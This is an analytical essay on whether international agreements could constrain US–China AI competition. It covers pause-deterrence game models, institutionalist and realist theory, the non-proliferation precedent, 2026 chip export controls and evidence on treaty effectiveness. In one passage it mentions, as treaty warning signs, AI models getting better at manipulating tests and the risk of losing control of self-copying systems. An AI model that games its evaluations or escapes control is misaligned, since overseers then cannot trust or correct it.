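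Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, develops a fuller model in which a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause, but either can secretly resume work. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least the same ratio, (T − R)/(T − P). With Gan's example payoffs of 3.2 for cheating, 2.5 for restraint and 1 for racing, the minimum is 32 per cent, so deterrence can work without near-certain detection. But at that minimum, a state that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it, and a government that fears a catastrophe might want much better odds.

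In Gan's model, the agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up with the paused leader faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. A follower with as much compute as the leader would be even harder to deter and would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the model shows why an agreement could fail even if neither government's intentions changed.

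A greater shared danger does not always make cooperation easier in Gan's model, because the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if a government would carry it out. When Gan assumes an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader initially prefers to stay paused even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat does not deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

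### Institutions work together with power

Keohane and Martin accept that states build institutions to serve their own interests, and that the distribution of power shapes those institutions. But they claim that institutions "make a significant difference in conjunction with power realities". They argue that NATO could not have kept the peace under every imaginable balance of power, but that its existence still mattered under a given balance. Likewise, an AI agreement between the United States and another country could favour the United States and still change what both countries did.

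Mearsheimer argued that institutionalism applied mainly to economics. Keohane and Martin reply that information should matter at least as much in security, because governments that don't know what a rival is doing tend to prepare for the worst. They think information can also ease worries about relative gains by showing whether a deal benefits both sides equally. This may be too hopeful for AI, since the weaker side could just as easily use a regular count of each side's chips to confirm that it was losing ground.

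Institutionalists cite several studies that find international rules and norms affect behavior, even after considering other explanations. Ronald Mitchell studied rules against oil pollution at sea and found that requirements for the kinds of tanks on ships greatly affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged. John Duffield found that NATO's norms kept its members' conventional force levels steadier than theories based on power alone could explain.

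Keohane and Martin also dispute Mearsheimer's account of the Falklands sanctions, which he thought Britain could have arranged without the European Community. They point to fierce arguments among its members and public protests in some countries, and say that the Community let Britain link sanctions to British contributions to the common budget. Outside the Community, only the Commonwealth and the United States gave significant support, and the Americans waited until war had broken out. That delay by a close ally suggests that the Community made a difference, though the United States may have hesitated because of its own interests in Latin America.

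### Breaches without bad intent

Keohane and the realists both usually assume that governments weigh up whether to cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that many breaches instead happen because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change faster than the state can adjust. Political scientists call this the managerial view because it treats compliance mainly as a problem for the parties to manage together and punishment as a poor tool.

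Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply, and they admit that nobody can prove this or the opposite. They argue that officials usually follow the rule because they don't have time to weigh the pros and cons of every treaty again, and that a colleague who wants to break it has to make a strong case. Negotiations can also change what a government thinks its interests are. Before the talks on the 1985 Vienna Convention to protect the ozone layer, the American position went through the State Department and at least nine other departments and offices, including NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency.

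An AI agreement could easily produce breaches of this kind. If a compute cap didn't specify whether post-training counted, two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company had exceeded it. A government might also not know what its own developers were doing. Permanent racing would be a wasteful punishment in either case. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating in one period out of 20, that punishment would end an honest agreement after 20 periods on average. The parties could ask for an explanation first, but that would give a real cheat more time. In the basic game, an extra period before retaliation raises the lowest workable δ from 0.50 to 0.71. Waiting is therefore practical mainly when inspectors detect breaches quickly and a secret lead takes a long time to build.

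Some evidence also fits the managerial view poorly. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, yet some still missed their targets, and governments with more political capacity did not comply better. Critics add that good compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention fully complied with quotas so high that the whale population crashed.

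### Pacts designed for distrust

Several proposals for AI apply institutionalist ideas. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a pact that doesn't depend on trust. Wagman argues that the two countries need to agree only on preventing a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves. They don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses.

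Under her proposal, specified development work would slow or stop before anyone reached a dangerous capability if warning signs showed that it was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Those signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating tests, or a sudden jump in a developer's use of compute. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the rational choice. In the game's terms, that means a small k and a large loss after discovery.

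Agreeing in advance to slow down if warning signs appear may be easier than agreeing to slow down now, because nobody has to give up much until then. But a lead would also be most valuable at that point, so q could be at its highest just as the restrictions took effect. Some of the signs would also be hard to see from outside. An inspector can count chips in a data centre, but would need access to a company's research to judge how much of it the company's models do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about access, and argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make training runs extremely hard to hide.

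Other proposals start with sharing information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that both countries would benefit from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and that the next breakthrough could come from China. Keohane warns that research-sharing schemes tend to attract countries with much to gain and little to offer, but if both countries have useful work to share, each has more reason to join and contribute.

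Whether to link AI to other issues is more disputed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) recommends that each side learn what the other fears and how it is managing the risk, and that these talks stay separate from the economic contest. Keohane's theory suggests that linkage can help, since a government that could lose a trade deal by breaking an AI agreement has another reason to comply. But linkage can also bring old quarrels into new talks, and an account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Linkage is therefore probably more useful for sustaining an AI agreement than for reaching one. The two governments were already mixing the subjects in September 2026, when they added AI to a trade meeting before the summit.

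### What institutionalists should expect

Better inspection would be the clearest test between institutionalism and realism. If the United States and China could discover a secret training run in weeks instead of a year, institutionalists would expect them to accept deeper limits even if the balance of power stayed the same, and realists would not. Institutionalists would also expect governments to build ways of monitoring each other before accepting burdensome limits, and sometimes to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit them in the short term. On the managerial view, breaches should become rarer when the parties clarify a rule or help a government supervise its companies, even without heavier penalties.

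Keohane and Martin suggest looking for cases in which the balance of power changed quickly while an institution stayed much the same. The evidence would favour institutionalism if states kept to the old rules for years, and realism if their behaviour soon followed the new balance. A single failure would prove little, since Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions sometimes matter. They use this argument to dismiss the International Energy Agency's weakness in 1979, and their doing so shows that institutionalists, too, can explain away awkward cases.

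A prediction is a fair test for AI only if it accounts for what governments believe about q before they negotiate. If Washington thinks a cheating rival would have an even chance of gaining a permanent lead, an institutionalist using these payoffs should expect Washington to refuse a limit, just as a realist would.

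## The third view: agreements bind the weaker parties and serve the stronger

An agreement can both reflect the balance of power and constrain people. Strong states may write rules that suit them and use them to restrict everyone else. The usual example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and may have stopped many others from building any. On this view, it is more useful to ask whom an AI agreement constrains and who benefits than to ask whether it constrains anyone or only reflects power.

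### Power picks the bargain

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner studied how governments had divided up radio, telephones and satellites. Most research on international rules concerned states that could not reach a deal they both wanted, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Krasner found that governments more often disagreed about which of several workable deals to choose. Economists call the set of such deals the Pareto frontier, where one party can do better only if another does worse. Krasner argued that power decides which of these deals the parties reach.

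*How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) describes a different game that shows the problem. Two players both want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Suppose the United States and China would each accept some common limit on AI, but the United States prefers a freeze on chip stocks and China prefers a ceiling on training runs. Each cell gives the American payoff, then the Chinese one.

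| | China backs a freeze | China backs a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **US backs a freeze** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US backs a ceiling** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Once both sides have settled on either limit, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so the difficulty is agreeing on which limit to adopt, not preventing cheating. Krasner's strong state can get the limit it prefers by deciding who takes part, moving first or changing the payoffs. If Washington commits itself to a freeze and refuses to discuss anything else, China does better to accept 2 than to hold out for 1.

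Stronger parties can use threats to get even better terms. If the United States could cut off China's chips and so lower China's payoff without a deal from 1 to −1, China should accept terms worth 0. China would have chosen to sign and would be better off than if it had refused, but worse off than before the threat. A claim that every member gains from a treaty therefore depends on what the alternative was and who created it.

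Patience can also delay a deal in this game. A government that cares about the future is more likely to keep an agreement, but it will live with the terms longer, so it has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Krasner's cases suggest that strong states accept common rules when they can't solve a problem alone. Governments never agreed on rules for international radio broadcasting or for observing other countries by satellite, where power was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did agree on rules for dividing up radio frequencies, because no country could do that alone, and the rules changed as national power changed. For now, the United States can restrict advanced chips with little help from China, so chip supply looks more like the satellite case than the frequency case.

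### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

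Countries accepted such unequal terms partly because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains, nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or force the rest to give up their right to build nuclear weapons. Many of the countries without nuclear weapons also had a superpower's protection, and could do without a bomb if they trusted it.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the regime to a cartel. They argue that the superpowers had to work together to coerce some countries into compliance, but could do so only because most countries complied voluntarily.

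For example, suppose 30 countries could build a bomb, stopping each one is worth 4 to the superpowers, and coercing each one costs 10. Coercing all of them would cost 300 for a benefit of 120, so the superpowers won't try. Now suppose 25 of the countries accept a bargain that costs the superpowers 1 per country. Coercing the other five costs 50, so the whole policy costs 75 for the same benefit of 120 and is worth doing. The coercion also protects the bargain, since a country is more willing to go without a bomb if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbours from getting one.

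In this account, the treaty does exactly what the superpowers wanted and also changes what other states do. That is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's claim that institutions have no independent effect, because the superpowers could not realistically have achieved the same result by force.

The rival superpowers had a particular reason to collude, since either would lose out if it denied the bomb to its allies while the other armed its own. Both had also seen how nuclear weapons could disrupt an alliance, the Americans with France and the Soviets with China. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

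In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the rough nuclear parity that forced both superpowers to accept the status quo. If Nuti is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, because the United States has a large lead in computing power and may not feel forced to accept an agreement.

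Enforcement was also selective. Strong states that enforce a rule can excuse the countries they need. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the forum, quotes President Carter's defence secretary as saying of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan later built nuclear weapons.

### Chip controls: constraint without consent

The United States already restricts other countries' computing power without a treaty. In October 2022 it limited China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. American law also covers many goods made abroad with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reports that the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay a $36 million penalty for sending foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei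 without a licence. Four months earlier, the American equipment maker Applied Materials had agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods it had shipped illegally to China.

Washington also relaxes the controls when that serves its interests. In January 2026 it began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, provided that they did not reduce the supply for American customers. In July it let the United Arab Emirates' government and some companies there receive AI chips without a licence, as part of a bargain whose terms the United States set. BIS cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States, and the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their own AI investments with investments in American data centres and other digital infrastructure.

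Renting remained a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could still train a model on them in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the bureau announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre starts using them for such customers.

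The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is roughly 750 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips for small projects, but not for a competitive frontier model.

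The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported monthly. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

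China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China could cut off the critical minerals that American industry depends on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which China kept minerals flowing and Washington held off on new technology restrictions. The November rule put that understanding at risk, though Xi still welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen two days after its release.

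American power also has legal limits. The bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's powers, which could make the rule vulnerable in court.

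### How far the controls have limited Chinese developers

Orders that the government blocked are some of the best evidence of constraint, because they show what companies wanted to buy. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The bureau returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were renting abroad in total.

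But a great deal of computing power still gets through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that renting provided about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and a third of what Chinese developers could use to train their most advanced models. These shares are uncertain because nobody knows the total. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, to within a factor of ten.

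The controls seem to have limited China's computing power much more than its models, partly because distillation has helped Chinese developers stay within six to eight months of American ones. The November rule could widen that gap. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 per cent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the growth of its frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter.

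Reports of late Chinese models are weaker evidence than they look. Zhipu (Z.AI) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed people familiar with the company, attributes the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The new rule had barely taken effect, and data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule may still push the release into 2027. Moonshot relies more on rented chips abroad, and expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips.

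Some companies quickly cut back their business with China. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. The chipmakers TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to Chinese customers after the new rule tightened the checks they must make.

The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, because it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content. The exemption matters because the company behind the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption loosely, much of the computing power they meant to restrict could remain available.

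### From controls to a treaty

Belfield proposes turning this kind of control into an agreement. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that pass the International AI Agency's checks could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a registry of owners. Later stages would add records of each transfer, random audits and security features built into the chips. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

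American export controls may require a government to satisfy Washington on military policy or investment before it can get chips. Belfield's plan would instead require it to meet a published safety standard. This would be fairer, provided the United States accepted the agency's decision to certify a country Washington disliked. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project and make agreements with adversaries only at the end. Other countries might then qualify for chips but still have little say over the most capable systems.

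*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes a stricter agreement to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. Under the draft, members would therefore deny AI chips and chipmaking supplies to countries that don't sign, impose sanctions and visa bans on them, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

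| Arrangement | Who sets the terms | What weaker parties get | Do the strongest limit themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mainly the two superpowers | Peaceful nuclear technology, and neighbours under the same rule | They promise to negotiate disarmament |
| American chip controls | The United States | Chips, if Washington allows it | No |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Member states, through an agency | Chips, if they meet the standard | They regulate their own developers |
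| Scher and colleagues' draft | A council led by the United States and China | Security benefits and permitted uses of AI | Yes, under the same training limits |

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would require more of the strongest states than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, since the United States would give up its lead. But the council would have only two founding members, who would decide whom to add. Countries outside it would have to follow limits that others could change.

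### Who gains, and for how long

Beijing complains that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back China's technology industry and keep the advantages of advanced AI for itself. American officials say they are protecting national security, and both accounts can be true. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness here, because the Soviet Union helped enforce non-proliferation as one of the countries allowed to keep its weapons, while Washington is asking China to accept a position like that of the countries without them.

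Countries with no frontier developer have different grounds for complaint. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor next door can receive with a monthly report. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that even in Israel, a friendly country, some chip designers face immediate disruption because the country is not on the approved list. The nuclear precedent also gives countries without a frontier developer reason to doubt promises of future benefits. More than 50 years after the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia.

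A country could also lose more by giving up frontier AI than by giving up nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations, but a limit on the most capable models would restrict their use in medicine and business as well as in war.

American control of chips may not last either. Some critics argue that restricting sales weakens that control by pushing China to build replacements. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would support its own chipmakers whatever Washington did, so American sales would simply add to China's total supply of chips. The Institute seems right about Beijing's intentions, but losing access to Nvidia's chips gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to make domestic ones work.

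Replacing Nvidia will take time. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and to stay three to four years behind on chip performance until at least 2030, chiefly because China lacks advanced memory. Huawei says its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

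If China eventually makes enough good chips to export them, an American-led agreement will become much harder to enforce, because a country that fails inspection could buy from Huawei. The agreement would then need China as an enforcer, just as non-proliferation needed the Soviet Union. Washington therefore has a reason to settle the terms early, while Beijing has a reason to wait. China would also have to change its own developers' behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that most of them publish their best models for anyone to download. Chip controls cannot take back a model that people already have.

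Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970, can point out that more than 30 countries have explored nuclear weapons but only nine have them today. Members without weapons benefited because each would have been less safe if its neighbours had all built bombs, and no superpower's threats had created that benefit. A similar bargain on AI could appeal to countries that fear a neighbour's AI-enabled cyberattacks more than they want a frontier developer of their own.

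The nuclear bargain lasted, however, because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A lasting bargain on compute would probably require the United States and China to worry more about everyone else's AI than about each other's, but in November 2026 the United States was still directing its strictest controls at China.

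## How to tell whether an agreement changed behaviour

All three views are consistent with governments keeping their agreements, so compliance alone cannot show which view is right. Political scientists have tried to work out what governments would have done without treaties on trade, money, pollution and nuclear weapons. Their disputes suggest what to look for in agreements on AI.

### Why a good compliance record can mislead

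By the mid-1990s, scholars who held the managerial view had found that states mostly keep their treaties, and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought it proved very little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and 15 in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds about equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so her count means little unless she also allows for how hard each piece was.

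States rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so most treaties that exist are ones their members find fairly easy to keep. This selection problem undermines the evidence about punishment. If a treaty requires little, its members gain little by cheating and nobody needs to punish them, but that doesn't show that they would keep a demanding treaty without penalties.

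Downs and colleagues use depth of cooperation as their measure of difficulty. They suggest estimating what a state would have done without a treaty either by assuming it would have carried on as it was when it signed or by extending its earlier trend. For AI, the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when the largest run so far is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the largest run has been doubling every year. The cap requires no reduction from the level at signing, but if the trend would have continued, the cap starts to bind after one year and after two holds the largest run to half what it would have been.

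### Why deeper agreements need stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues illustrate the link between depth and punishment with a model of two states that tax each other's imports. Leaders in each state gain politically by protecting local industries, so without a treaty both set tariffs of 100 per cent, although both would do better if both cut them. A treaty requires equal cuts. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods, n. Each state gives the next period a weight, δ, of 0.95. The treaty holds if

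extra gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + … + δ<sup>n</sup>)

The right-hand side is what the cheat loses during the punishment. In the model, the temptation to cheat grows with the square of the cut, while the benefit of the treaty grows more slowly. Suppose that a cut of 5 points is worth 10 per period to each state, and that a cheat gains an extra 12. The cheat loses 9.5 if the treaty is suspended for one period, which is too little to deter it, but 18.5 if the treaty is suspended for two, which is enough. If the treaty instead requires a cut of 20 points and the benefit grows in proportion to the cut, the benefit rises to 40 but the temptation rises to 192, so the punishment has to last six periods.

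With the illustrative payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, a 5 per cent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. Beyond that point, a party gains more by cheating than it could ever lose from punishment. The penalty therefore has to match the gain from cheating, and one that only matches the harm to the other side may be too small.

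The argument applies only where states have something to gain by cheating. If they just need a common procedure, such as a shared format for reporting accidents, nobody benefits from breaking it and penalties are unnecessary. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if most international rules were of that kind. They also think that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. So if behaviour changes after a treaty is signed, something else may well have caused the change.

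Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked for the same link in real agreements. He and two colleagues read the texts of 50 environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or other means of enforcement. They then scored each agreement for depth and enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation.

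That is a strong relationship, but Downs admits that the depth score was crude. It measured how much members' behaviour had changed since they signed, including changes that might have happened without the agreement. The correlation also doesn't show that penalties caused the deeper cuts, because governments that seriously intend to cut pollution may also be more willing to accept penalties. World trade rules fit the same pattern. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the Uruguay Round of negotiations, they also removed each party's power to veto a ruling in its own dispute. Governments seem to want stronger penalties when they ask more of one another, but it is harder to establish whether they are right to.

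Downs also explains why the number of punishments is a poor measure of whether enforcement matters. Punishments are rare both when the threat of them deters states from breaking the rules and when states would have complied anyway.

### One treaty, two estimates

The best-known attempt to measure the selection problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, for example by refusing importers the foreign currency they need. Researchers can compare countries before and after acceptance because countries accepted it in different years and the Fund recorded which ones had restrictions each year. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

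Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. In the raw figures, countries restricted payments in 26 per cent of years when they had signed and 76 per cent of years when they had not. But the Fund usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed.

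Von Stein compares this to a badly designed drug trial. If patients choose whether to take the drug, those who take it will differ from those who don't, and a doctor who compares the groups cannot separate the drug's effect from the effect of those differences. Well-designed trials avoid this by assigning patients at random, which nobody can do with countries and treaties.

Researchers can allow for differences they can measure, such as economic growth and foreign reserves. The difficulty is what they can't measure, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. In simplified form, the problem looks like this:

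tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict = measured factors + effect of signing + e

Here u and e stand for everything the researcher has not measured. If governments that believe in open markets are both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, u and e are negatively correlated, and the effect of that belief shows up in an ordinary analysis as an effect of the treaty. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for countries that signed. After correcting for it, she found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that.

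She concluded that Article VIII mostly works as a screen. A country has to put effort into meeting the Fund's standard before it can sign, so investors can infer from its signature that it is probably serious about keeping its markets open. That information is useful, but it comes from the entry requirement rather than the promise.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government may sign because it expects to comply, and then face a crisis that tempts it to restrict payments. Because it has staked its reputation, it may try harder to avoid restrictions than a similar government that never signed. They add that some governments may remove restrictions early because they intend to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the improvement before signing. Von Stein had considered this and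 doubted it. Some countries brought restrictions back soon after they signed, which a government worried about its reputation would be unlikely to do, and future signatories had fewer restrictions than other countries long before they signed.

Simmons and Hopkins also found faults in von Stein's statistics. One of her variables predicted signing so perfectly that the method could not produce reliable estimates. For countries one year past their last restriction, the effect was 12.9 percentage points with her correction for selection and 16.4 when they reran her model without it. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the gap between von Stein's results and Simmons's original ones. Most came from other choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country last had restrictions.

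Their own method was to match 66 countries that signed with others that had been just as likely to sign but didn't, and that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They also compared countries' openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement, as signs of a government's political will. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, countries that signed were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the real effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

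Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured, and von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about them. The two sides therefore never settled how much of the effect was selection. They also disagreed about how long the effect lasted, and the matched comparison stops one year after signing. Even in von Stein's estimate, some constraint remains in the first year. In later work on Article VIII, Warren and co-authors found that a government's compliance also depends on whether it has moved to the left or the right, so one government's promise may constrain the next government less.

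### Evidence on nuclear weapons

An AI treaty would have more in common with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than with rules on foreign currency, and the selection problem is worse for the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes three kinds of country that might join. The first never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty changes nothing. The second wants them but joins because of pressure from allies or to get help with nuclear power, and inspections then make them harder to build. In the third, the leaders who joined did not want nuclear weapons but their successors do, and find it difficult to leave without revealing their plans. The treaty constrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data because governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it.

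Of 13 earlier studies that tested for a link between membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proliferation, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to improve on these studies by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to do so. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 per cent chance. At those rates, the chance over ten years would be about 50 per cent for a non-member and 11 per cent for a member.

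CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result. But few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so recoding a few cases can change the findings. CSIS suspects that statistics alone may never isolate the treaty's effect. The treaty probably held some countries back, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

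### Evidence across hundreds of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of many kinds of treaty. Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's impact. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security mostly did not.

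The 82 studies measured very different things, so the researchers combined their Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. It shows the direction of an effect and how sure researchers can be of it, but not its size. An individual treaty can also work even if the average result for treaties of its type is weak, so the weak result for security treaties does not contradict Fuhrmann and Lupu.

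Enforcement was the design feature associated with success. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that adding enforcement mechanisms could make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. This agrees with Downs and has the same weakness, because governments may attach penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to take seriously. Poirier offers another explanation in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, that negotiating a treaty may matter more than enforcing it later.

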